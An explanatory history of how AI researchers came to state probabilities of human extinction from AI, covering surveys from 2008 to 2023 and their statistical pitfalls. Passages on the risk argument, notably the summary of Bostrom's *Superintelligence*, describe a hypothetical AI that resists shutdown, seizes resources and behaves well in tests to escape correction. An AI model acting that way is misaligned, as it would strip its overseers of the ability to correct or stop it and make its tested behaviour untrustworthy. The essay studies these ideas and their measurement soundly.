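# How AI researchers came to state a non-zero probability of human extinction, 2008 to 2026

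## What a stated probability of human extinction means

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some of the people who study or build AI think this could end in human extinction. They worry in particular that people might use a very powerful system to make weapons, or that the system might pursue goals its developers never intended and resist attempts to stop it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction by repeated experiment, so people who want to convey how worried they are often state a probability.

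Non-zero estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have been in print since 2008. That year, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses about various disasters, and the median guess for extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 was 5%. On September 9, 2026, Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that AI researchers had shaken the world the day before by acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. One of them, Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance above 10%.

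By 2026, researchers may have changed their beliefs about the risk of extinction. Or they may have believed much the same as before and become more willing to say it, with more prominent people speaking and a larger audience listening. Telling these apart requires knowing what each figure refers to, because the 5% of 2008 and the 10% of 2026 were not measured in the same way.

### A belief, not a count

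A probability of human extinction is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). It differs from an insurer's estimate that a driver has a 5% chance of crashing this year, which is a frequency based on counting crashes among similar drivers. *What is "p(doom)"?*, on the reference site AISafety.info, compares it to a sports fan's guess about two teams that have never met. A fan who gives team A a 20% chance of winning might bet against it at 4 to 1, risking $4 to win $1, with no past results to go on. But the fan learns who won, and after a few hundred matches anyone can check whether the teams given a 20% chance won about a fifth of the time. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to collect on a bet or check the forecast.

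There also could not be any past human extinctions to count. Thomas (2024) observes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that people could never discover in their own past a catastrophe that permanently wiped out life on Earth, because they would not exist to discover it.

One can still count events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, and Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried this with several "reference classes", sets of events similar enough to supply a starting rate. When a newly capable species appears, between none and 67% of other species die out over fifty years, depending on the data, with a weighted average of 6.7%. The chance that asteroids, supernovae or bioweapons wipe out humanity in the same period is at most 0.056%. Freitas-Groff also looked at inventions that once seemed threatening. None of them has ended humanity, which would suggest a rate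 of zero, but that is too confident for a short list. The usual correction adds half an extinction and half a survival to the tally, so the estimated rate for *n* inventions becomes 0.5/(*n* + 1). This gives 5% for a list of nine inventions and 0.5% for a list of ninety-nine, and the length of the list depends entirely on someone's opinion about which inventions looked threatening at the time.

Freitas-Groff estimated the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and called the exercise rough. Although the method relied on counting, choosing what to count still involved guesswork.

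Most people who give these figures admit that they are rough guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, according to Axios. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. So if a researcher says 10% in one interview and 20% in the next, the difference may reflect mood rather than a change of mind.

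The main reason to use numbers still is that words are less precise. *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist when asked for her own figure. The interviewer asked whether that meant 0%, and she said no, it was more like 15%.

### Doom, extinction and disempowerment

Khan was asked about her "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause the worst kind of catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the expression, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where people often discussed the dangers of AI. Tyler used it to mean the end of the world from any cause, not AI in particular. Tyler wondered why people had "so consistently overestimated" p(doom) and suspected that they wanted attention. "Doom sells," Tyler wrote,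 noting that people paid attention when the astronomer Martin Rees wrote of a probability of 0.5 in a book.

The expression later attached itself to AI, but it never acquired a fixed event. Three terms help here:

- *Extinction* is the death of every human being.
- *Disempowerment* means that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.
- *Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which includes disempowerment.

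A disaster can kill a large share of humanity without being existential. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential.

Most definitions of p(doom) refer to existential catastrophe, but many listeners take it to mean extinction. Nathan Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people can therefore give the same p(doom) when one expects everybody to die and the other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and most people live rather well. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagines the opposite case, in which Alice and Bob both think disempowerment very likely and neither is particularly worried about extinction. Alice says 90% and Bob says 5%, so they believe they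 disagree about the future, when they only disagree about whether "doom" includes disempowerment.

Something like this happened to Christiano in 2023, when the headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave his figure as 50%. The figure came from a podcast on which he had spoken of perhaps "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. On the same podcast he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. His written estimates from that spring were 46% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% for an AI takeover, and 11% for a takeover that kills most people. Even the 11% is not quite a probability of extinction, because it includes takeovers that some people survive. An editor could have accurately reported any of the three written estimates, but each is for a different outcome.

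The size of the gap also depends on the danger. At the 2008 conference, the median guess was 10% for nuclear war killing at least a billion people before 2100 and 1% for it causing extinction. For superintelligent AI, Sandberg and Bostrom found a median of 5% for both outcomes. The participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster on that scale would leave few survivors, if any.

### By when, and assuming what?

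Even figures that refer only to extinction may cover different periods. The readings of p(doom) that King lists include the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that it ever does.

Converting a probability of extinction from one period to another is easy if the risk stays constant. With a yearly risk *r*, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *r*)^10. If the risk over the decade is 10%, that chance is 0.9, so *r* is about 0.0105, or 1.05% a year. This is slightly above 1% because humanity faces each year's risk only if it has survived the years before. At the same yearly risk, the probability of extinction within a century is 65%. A 5% risk between 2008 and 2100 amounts to about 0.56% per decade, so a figure above 10% for a single decade is at least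 eighteen times as high.

The assumption of constant risk fails badly here, so that difference may not reflect an enormous change of opinion. Superintelligence could not kill anyone in 2009, because it did not exist. Someone at the Oxford conference who expected it around 2060 would have placed nearly all of the 5% after that date. If the same person now expects it by 2035, their figure for the coming decade will rise sharply, even if they think superintelligence is exactly as dangerous as before.

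For this reason it helps to ask for a *conditional estimate*, a probability that assumes something else happens first. Take a researcher who gives a 50% chance to superintelligence arriving within ten years, and a 20% chance to extinction within those ten years if it does arrive. Leaving aside any other way that AI might kill everyone, the overall figure is

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10%.

This researcher can truthfully answer "20%" to one journalist and "10%" to another. A second researcher might feel sure that superintelligence is coming within the decade and think there is a 10% chance that it will kill everyone, which also makes 10% overall. The two disagree about both how soon superintelligence will come and how dangerous it is, but nobody could tell that from their overall figures.

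Most stated probabilities already allow for the safety research, laws and caution that the speaker expects, but some describe what would happen if nobody made an effort. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15% allowing for expected efforts, and at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption. A speaker who quotes the higher number is often arguing for prevention, and a listener who takes it as a forecast will think the speaker more pessimistic than they are. The physicist Michael Nielsen has complained of a related habit in the AI industry of treating p(doom) as a fixed fact that one's own choices cannot change.

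People who collect these figures know that they are hard to compare. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, carries a warning that conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary, and that readers should compare the entries with caution. Like nearly all such charts, it still places every estimate on one scale from 0% to 100%.

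### One survey, three headlines

Surveys can settle the wording in advance, so that everyone at least answers the same question. They bring a different difficulty, which is how to boil many answers down to one. Suppose that ten researchers give these probabilities of extinction, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. With ten answers, the median is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are both 5%, so it is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 163/10, or 16.3%. Four of the ten people gave 10% or more. A newspaper could correctly report that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction, that researchers on average put it at 16%, or that four in ten put it at 10% or higher.

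The mean is so much higher than the median because the two most worried people account for 120 of the 163 percentage points. If the last researcher said 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 10.3% and the median would not change. Neither measure is always better. The median describes the middle of the group and ignores how extreme the other answers are, which is a strength if the 80% is a careless answer and a weakness if that researcher knows something the others don't.

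Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers and warned that some may have meant zero. If the two people who answered zero in the example had left the question blank, the median of the remaining eight answers would be 7.5% and the mean 20.4%, even though no one was more worried.

### "Non-zero"

Some people give no figure and say only that the risk is "non-zero". Taken literally, this conveys almost no information. Physicists have put the yearly chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth below one in a trillion, and even one in a trillion is non-zero. There is a decent reason to avoid assigning zero to almost any claim about the future. The ordinary rule for updating on evidence multiplies a credence by the strength of the evidence, so a credence of exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever one later learns. A careful person would therefore call nearly every risk non-zero, including risks they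 never think about. Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026), published a month before the Axios story, had the words "not zero" in its headline, which could mean one in a million or 15%.

People seldom mention negligible risks, so listeners take "non-zero chance" to mean more than a chance above zero, and they are often right. In September 2026, Axios understated Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% by calling it a "non-zero chance". A reader who saw only that phrase could have mistaken an alarming estimate for a platitude.

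According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork in 2024 that the risk was non-zero and worth researching carefully. But he declined to estimate it, saying "it is nonsense to put a probability on it" when experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely. At least one widely read list of p(doom) figures still records his answer as ">0%", in the same column as the percentages other people gave.

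## Early estimates and public dismissals, 2008 to 2016

In July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom circulated an informal survey at a four-day conference in Oxford on the full range of catastrophes. Most of the respondents did not work on AI. They were mainly academics who studied particular kinds of catastrophe. Their median guess for the chance of human extinction from any cause before 2100 was 19%. Among individual causes, superintelligent AI tied for the highest estimate, at 5%, with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom.

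Few people now worry about nanotechnology weapons, so the tie suggests that these participants took speculative technologies seriously in general, not just AI. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that several biases might have affected the answers. For example, people tend to give a higher total when a danger is split into named parts. They also overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and human extinction presumably came easily to mind at a conference about it. The participants disagreed about what governments should do. Some wanted to avoid funding AI, while others wanted crash programs to make sure the right people got it first.

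AI researchers held their own meeting seven months later, and most were not worried. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up a panel of about 25 leading researchers to discuss the field's long-term future. They met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" among the panelists about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

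The panel gave no probability. It proposed telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. They felt comfortable partly because AI was progressing slowly, at a pace researchers openly called disappointing. The panelists thought that futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on utopia and catastrophe and neglected nearer problems such as privacy, malicious software and legal liability. They wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, later wrote in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings came from outside AI and that the panel found them too alarmist.

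Not all AI researchers had shared the panel's view, and some were worried decades before anyone asked them for a percentage. In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Among other things, he asked them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

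### Asking researchers by email

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a member of the forum LessWrong, began emailing AI researchers to ask for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". By this he meant a general AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe, so the estimate was conditional on someone building such a system. Kruel told the researchers that he was not a journalist, had no academic post, and would publish their answers on a community blog. The later wording of the question, in his *Interview series on risks from AI*, added a limit of 100 years.

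Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind a year earlier, said his answer depended on definitions, because extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year version he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

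Legg said all this under his own name while running research at DeepMind, a company that meant to build the technology he was worried about. Hardly anyone outside LessWrong seems to have noticed at the time. Legg expected the subject to remain "fringe" until people thought that human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a profile on the New Zealand website NZEDGE, singled out the interview as revealing. According to TIME, Legg also regularly discussed the risks with DeepMind job applicants.

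Many of the other respondents thought the question was silly. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, wrote, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." He saw no reason why a machine would want power unless someone deliberately built it to, and argued that a program which learns becomes better informed but no more intelligent. Peter Bentley of University College London, in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* (2012), thought it more likely that "your pot plant will take over the world". Michael Littman, who worked on machines that learn by trial and error, answered "epsilon", the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small positive quantity, in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* (2011). He complained that people asked about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, after every demonstration of a learning robot, and that this stopped all useful discussion of the research.

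Others objected to the wording or to the idea of giving a number. William Uther, in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* (2012), called the question poorly specified. Uther wrote that most researchers were building tools that carried out tasks, and that an off switch would deal with most Skynet-style problems. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, said that "probability" made little sense here unless one dropped the word's mathematical meaning. Wang refused to give a number but accepted that AI could lead to human extinction, as could physics, chemistry and biology, and did not think this a reason to stop.

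Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, did give a number: 0.01% for this century. This was not because he thought powerful AI was a long way off. Nilsson gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2100, and a 90% chance that such a system would make itself vastly superhuman within five years. Multiplying these gives roughly an 81% chance of superhuman AI at around the end of the century. If extinction has only a 0.01% chance overall, then the chance that superhuman AI causes it is

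0.0001 / 0.81 ≈ 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,000.

A commenter on LessWrong found this combination odd. Another defended it, arguing that machines built to automate production need not aim to take over the world. Nilsson and Legg both expected human-level AI fairly soon, but they disagreed greatly about what would happen next.

Kruel wrote to a large number of researchers, many of whom declined to answer or answered only in private. One would not comment publicly, and another's employer prohibited such interviews. A third felt too poorly informed to express a firm opinion publicly but added that "in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming". Some researchers therefore had views they would not publish, but it is unclear from these replies whether their private estimates were high or low.

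Skeptics also had a reason to keep quiet, because commenters on LessWrong picked their answers apart. "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot," one expert remarked. Some commenters, including Paul Christiano, worried that Kruel's questions might make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about risk. The respondents were whoever chose to write back, so averaging their answers would be meaningless.

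### The Müller and Bostrom survey

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried a more systematic approach in 2012 and 2013, sending a short questionnaire to about 550 people. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, because they thought familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" would put some experts off. In the last main question, they asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

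Müller and Bostrom put the questions to four groups:

| Group | Answered | Response rate | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
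| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The 18% is not directly comparable with the 5% of 2008, because it is a mean rather than a median, has no deadline, and assumes that people build the machine. The questionnaire did not define "existential catastrophe", so a respondent could have counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

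The overall mean also depends heavily on who answered. People who attended the conferences on general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and without them the mean drops to about 12%. The most-cited researchers gave 8%, a third of the 24% given by the conference group. One possible reason is that they were less sure superintelligence would follow. Their median chance of it within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence was 50%, compared with 90% among the conference group. If that were the only difference, and if all the danger came from superintelligence, one would expect the most-cited researchers to give very roughly 24% × 50/90, or 13%. Their figure was lower, so they probably also thought superintelligence would be less dangerous.

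Still, 8% is a remarkable probability of existential catastrophe for the field's most-cited researchers to give, only four years after the AAAI panel recommended reassuring the public. This does not establish that opinions had changed, because the two groups were not the same and the panel never published individual estimates. It does show that researchers who answered anonymously could be considerably more concerned than the panel's collective statement suggested.

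People who thought the subject absurd may have ignored the questionnaire, which would have skewed the results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for arguing that computers could not do what human minds do, refused to take part and let Müller and Bostrom quote his reply, in which he called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them by email and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected the machines to arrive later than respondents did. But three people are far too few to settle the matter, and Müller and Bostrom compared only the two groups' dates, not their views on how dangerous the machines would be.

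In May 2015 the security company Sophos reported the result under the headline "1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat". Sophos had mistaken an average probability of 18% for a share of experts. A mean of 18% could come from a group in which nearly everyone gives about 18% and nobody thinks catastrophe likely, or from one in which 18% of people are certain of disaster and everyone else rules it out.

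### Warnings without numbers

Until 2014, most of the people who publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction were not AI researchers. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, told a physics conference in Copenhagen in August 2011 that an AI superior to humans would wipe us out. In *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blogger in the audience wished they had something intelligent to tell him.

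Far more famous people took up the subject in May 2014, when *The Independent* published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that if a superior alien civilization sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly tell it to call when it got here, but that humanity was treating AI in much the same way.

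Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in the summer and gave the fullest version of the argument. Bostrom started from the claim that a system can be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, including one its makers would find pointless. He argued that most goals are easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and acquires resources, so a superintelligence would have a reason to resist being switched off and to take what humans need. It might also behave well while it was weak to keep its makers from correcting it, which would make good behavior in tests poor evidence of safety. Bostrom reported the results of his survey with Müller in the book but gave no overall probability of his own that AI would end humanity.

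The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, writing that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". He gave no percentage with either warning, though he later gave several. Hawking told the BBC that December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", also without estimating how likely this was.

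In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark and Tallinn had helped to found, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Musk and Hawking, but also Horvitz, Selman, Legg, and the leading neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The letter gave no probability and did not mention extinction. It referred to avoiding "potential pitfalls", and the accompanying research agenda covered unemployment and the law as well as keeping control of AI. LeCun, who has long dismissed fears of extinction, could sign it without contradicting himself. The signatures therefore show that safety had become a respectable topic for AI researchers, but they are weak evidence of how many signatories feared human extinction.

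In his slides, Selman described a "change in sentiment" among a good fraction of AI researchers in the five years after the Asilomar meeting. The main reason he gave was that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". Programs had become much better at recognizing images and speech, and progress no longer looked disappointing. This is one researcher's impression and not a poll, but Selman had chaired the skeptical panel and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the change. The change he described began with beliefs about how fast AI was advancing, and it may have affected beliefs about extinction only indirectly, by making it seem less remote.

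### Why the skeptics objected

The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. Ng had sat on the 2009 panel, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. In March 2015 he said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day have too many people, but nobody has set foot there, and there is nothing useful to do about it yet. Ng saw no clear path from existing programs to machines with a will of their own, and he thought talk of killer robots distracted people from the loss of jobs to automation, which was already approaching.

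Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars works only if superintelligence is far away and early research is useless. Many of his colleagues also thought superintelligence was far away. The assumption that early research was useless was more doubtful, because Bostrom had argued that the problem might take decades to solve. Russell later replied that AI companies were more like people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what everyone would breathe.

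Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, objected in more detail in a November 2014 blog post. He called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". In his view, people saw real progress on one narrow ability, such as labeling pictures, and wrongly concluded that machines were close to having intentions. A program that labels a picture of a cat does not know what a cat is, or that there is a world with cats in it. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, thirty years of work might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

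Brooks's argument was a good answer to the many people in 2014 who imagined that a machine might suddenly wake up and hate us. It is less effective against Bostrom, who argued that a system could be dangerous without any feelings about humans if it pursued a harmless-sounding goal very competently. Brooks could still reply that such competence would require the kind of understanding that machines lacked. In that case, the two disagree mostly about how long such a system will take to build.

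Neither Ng nor Brooks stated a probability of extinction. Their arguments imply that it was tiny for the next few decades, but leave open how likely extinction would be once someone had built a superintelligence.

### A date is not a risk estimate

In September 2016, a panel convened by Stanford University published a report for the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* that found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel observed that nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to do so in the near future. Its finding covered only imminent threats, so it did not rule out a serious threat later.

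Later that month Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and another member of the 2009 panel, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* entitled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni distrusted the Müller and Bostrom survey, partly because so many of its respondents came from conferences on general intelligence and so few from the list of most-cited authors. He had therefore polled the Fellows of AAAI, an honor that the association gives to its most distinguished members. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of the 193 Fellows he wrote to, 80 answered:

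- none chose "in the next 10 years";
- 6 (7.5%) chose "in the next 10–25 years";
- 54 (67.5%) chose "in more than 25 years";
- 20 (25%) chose "never".

Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence to be beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine in November with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about any threat to humanity. Russell was plainly worried, even though he was one of the Fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he suspected that the experts he surveyed had put too little probability on late dates. Müller and Bostrom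 had asked their respondents about the danger directly, and Dafoe and Russell noted that more than half of those respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's poll could not show how dangerous experts thought superintelligence would be. Its question was about a date, and an expert who expects superintelligence in 2060 may think it harmless or may think it will probably kill everyone. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the philosophy conference participants, Greek association members and most-cited authors gave median dates between 2048 and 2050, but their mean probabilities of existential catastrophe were 18%, 6% and 8% respectively. Etzioni's criticism of that survey's sample was fair, but a better sample could not make up for his own poll's lack of a question about risk.

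His poll would have been a reasonable basis for a narrower article saying that most experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Fellows who expected it after 2041 probably thought the risk before then was small, and the 20 who answered "never" presumably saw no risk from it at all. But the poll does not show how dangerous the other 60 thought superintelligence would be. Another group of researchers had asked about the danger that same year, in a much larger survey of authors at machine-learning conferences.

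## Surveys of conference authors, 2016 to 2024

That survey ran in May and June 2016. It produced the most quoted number in the debate, a median probability of 5% that advanced AI will turn out "extremely bad" for humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts in Berkeley, California, conducted it with four colleagues, including Allan Dafoe. They wrote to researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, regardless of their views on safety. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted, or 21%, responded.

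Like Müller and Bostrom, they asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, here ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their definition was stricter, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability was 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst.

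The 5% is therefore a conditional estimate with no deadline, and extinction is only an example of the outcome it refers to.

Grace (2017) wrote in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that nearly four times as many researchers had not answered this question as had, and that nobody knew the non-respondents' views. The invitation offered money and described the topic only as progress in the field, so that people would not decide whether to take part based on their opinions about risk.

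### A lower figure in 2019

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) put nearly the same question to authors from the 2018 meetings of the two conferences, mostly in the autumn of 2019. They contacted 2,652 people, of whom 524 (20%) responded. They also recontacted the people who had answered in 2016. Across both groups, 373 people answered the question about outcomes, and their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

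The two questions were not quite the same, which may explain part of the apparent fall of more than half between 2016 and 2019. Most of the 2019 respondents read about a less capable machine, one that could outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A machine that still needs people for the other tasks may seem less likely to end humanity. AI Impacts later warned that changes like this made much of the 2019 data hard to compare with its own. When Zhang and colleagues combined all five outcomes into a single score, they found no significant difference from 2016.

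Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again and could match 49 people's forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The year by which the group gave even odds of its arrival moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance in so small a group. For the question about outcomes, they pooled old and new respondents, so their results don't show whether the 2016 respondents had become more or less worried.

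### How a narrower event got a higher probability

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022. It reports contacting about 4,271 authors from the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML, of whom 738 (17%) responded. Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was again 5%. A quarter of respondents gave this outcome no chance, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

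Grace had come to think that "extremely bad" was too vague, so she added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and the other for the probability that human inability to control future AI systems would cause it. Neither question was conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, and each went to a different random group of respondents.

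The second event, in which people lose control of an AI system and it kills everyone, is only one way AI could cause human extinction. AI could also do so by helping someone make a weapon, for example. The second event therefore cannot be more probable than the broader one, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader event.

No respondent had contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. Grace suggested that the two groups might have differed by chance, with the median "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%". People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, which makes the median jump. If 51 out of 100 people answer 5% or less and 49 answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two people then move from 5% to 10%, the median rises to 10%.

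In 2022, the mean answer was 15.7% for the broader event and 20.5% for the narrower one, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. By a rough estimate, given how widely the answers varied, two random groups of this size would show a gap at least that large about one time in twelve even if the wording made no difference, so chance is a reasonable explanation for the 2022 result.

It became a poor one the next year, when AI Impacts put the same questions to much larger groups and got the same pattern. It also added a third version with a limit of 100 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results:

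| What might cause extinction or disempowerment | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In 2023 the first two means differed by 3.2 points, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, so the wording probably did affect the answers. A likely reason is that a named cause, such as "human inability to control" AI, makes a disaster easier to imagine than a general phrase like "future AI advances" does. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this kind of error in 1983, when they wrote that people often judge a detailed story more probable than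 a general statement that includes it.

If a few extra words can move the median from 5% to 10%, the answers are too imprecise to distinguish those two probabilities. They can still reveal larger differences, since a group that considered extinction absurd would not have given a median of 5% or 10%.

As expected, the mean was lower with the 100-year limit (14.4%) than without it (16.2%). Taken at face value, these figures imply that respondents expected nearly all the danger to come within a century. But respondents may have paid little attention to the limit, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

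### The 2023 survey

The 2023 survey was by far the largest of the three. AI Impacts added authors from three more conferences and a journal, reached 18,459 working email addresses in October, and paid $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. It received 2,778 responses, or 15%. These are the results of all four surveys on the question with five outcomes:

| Year | Responses | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
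|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | 21% | 5% | – | – |
| 2019 | 524 of 2,652 | 20% | 2% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 | 17% | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 | 15% | 5% | 9% | 38% |

By this measure, researchers were somewhat less worried in October 2023 than in 2022, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared in between. The new venues do not seem to explain the fall, because where Grace and colleagues checked, respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same opinions as everyone else.

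The mean of 9% is also hard to reconcile with the mean of 16.2% on the direct question. It ought to be the higher of the two, because "extremely bad" outcomes should include extinction and disempowerment, and assuming that very powerful machines exist should raise the probability. Part of the explanation may be that dividing 100% among several outcomes reminds people of the other possibilities. It cannot be the whole explanation, because respondents also divided 100% in 2022, when the two means were only about two points apart.

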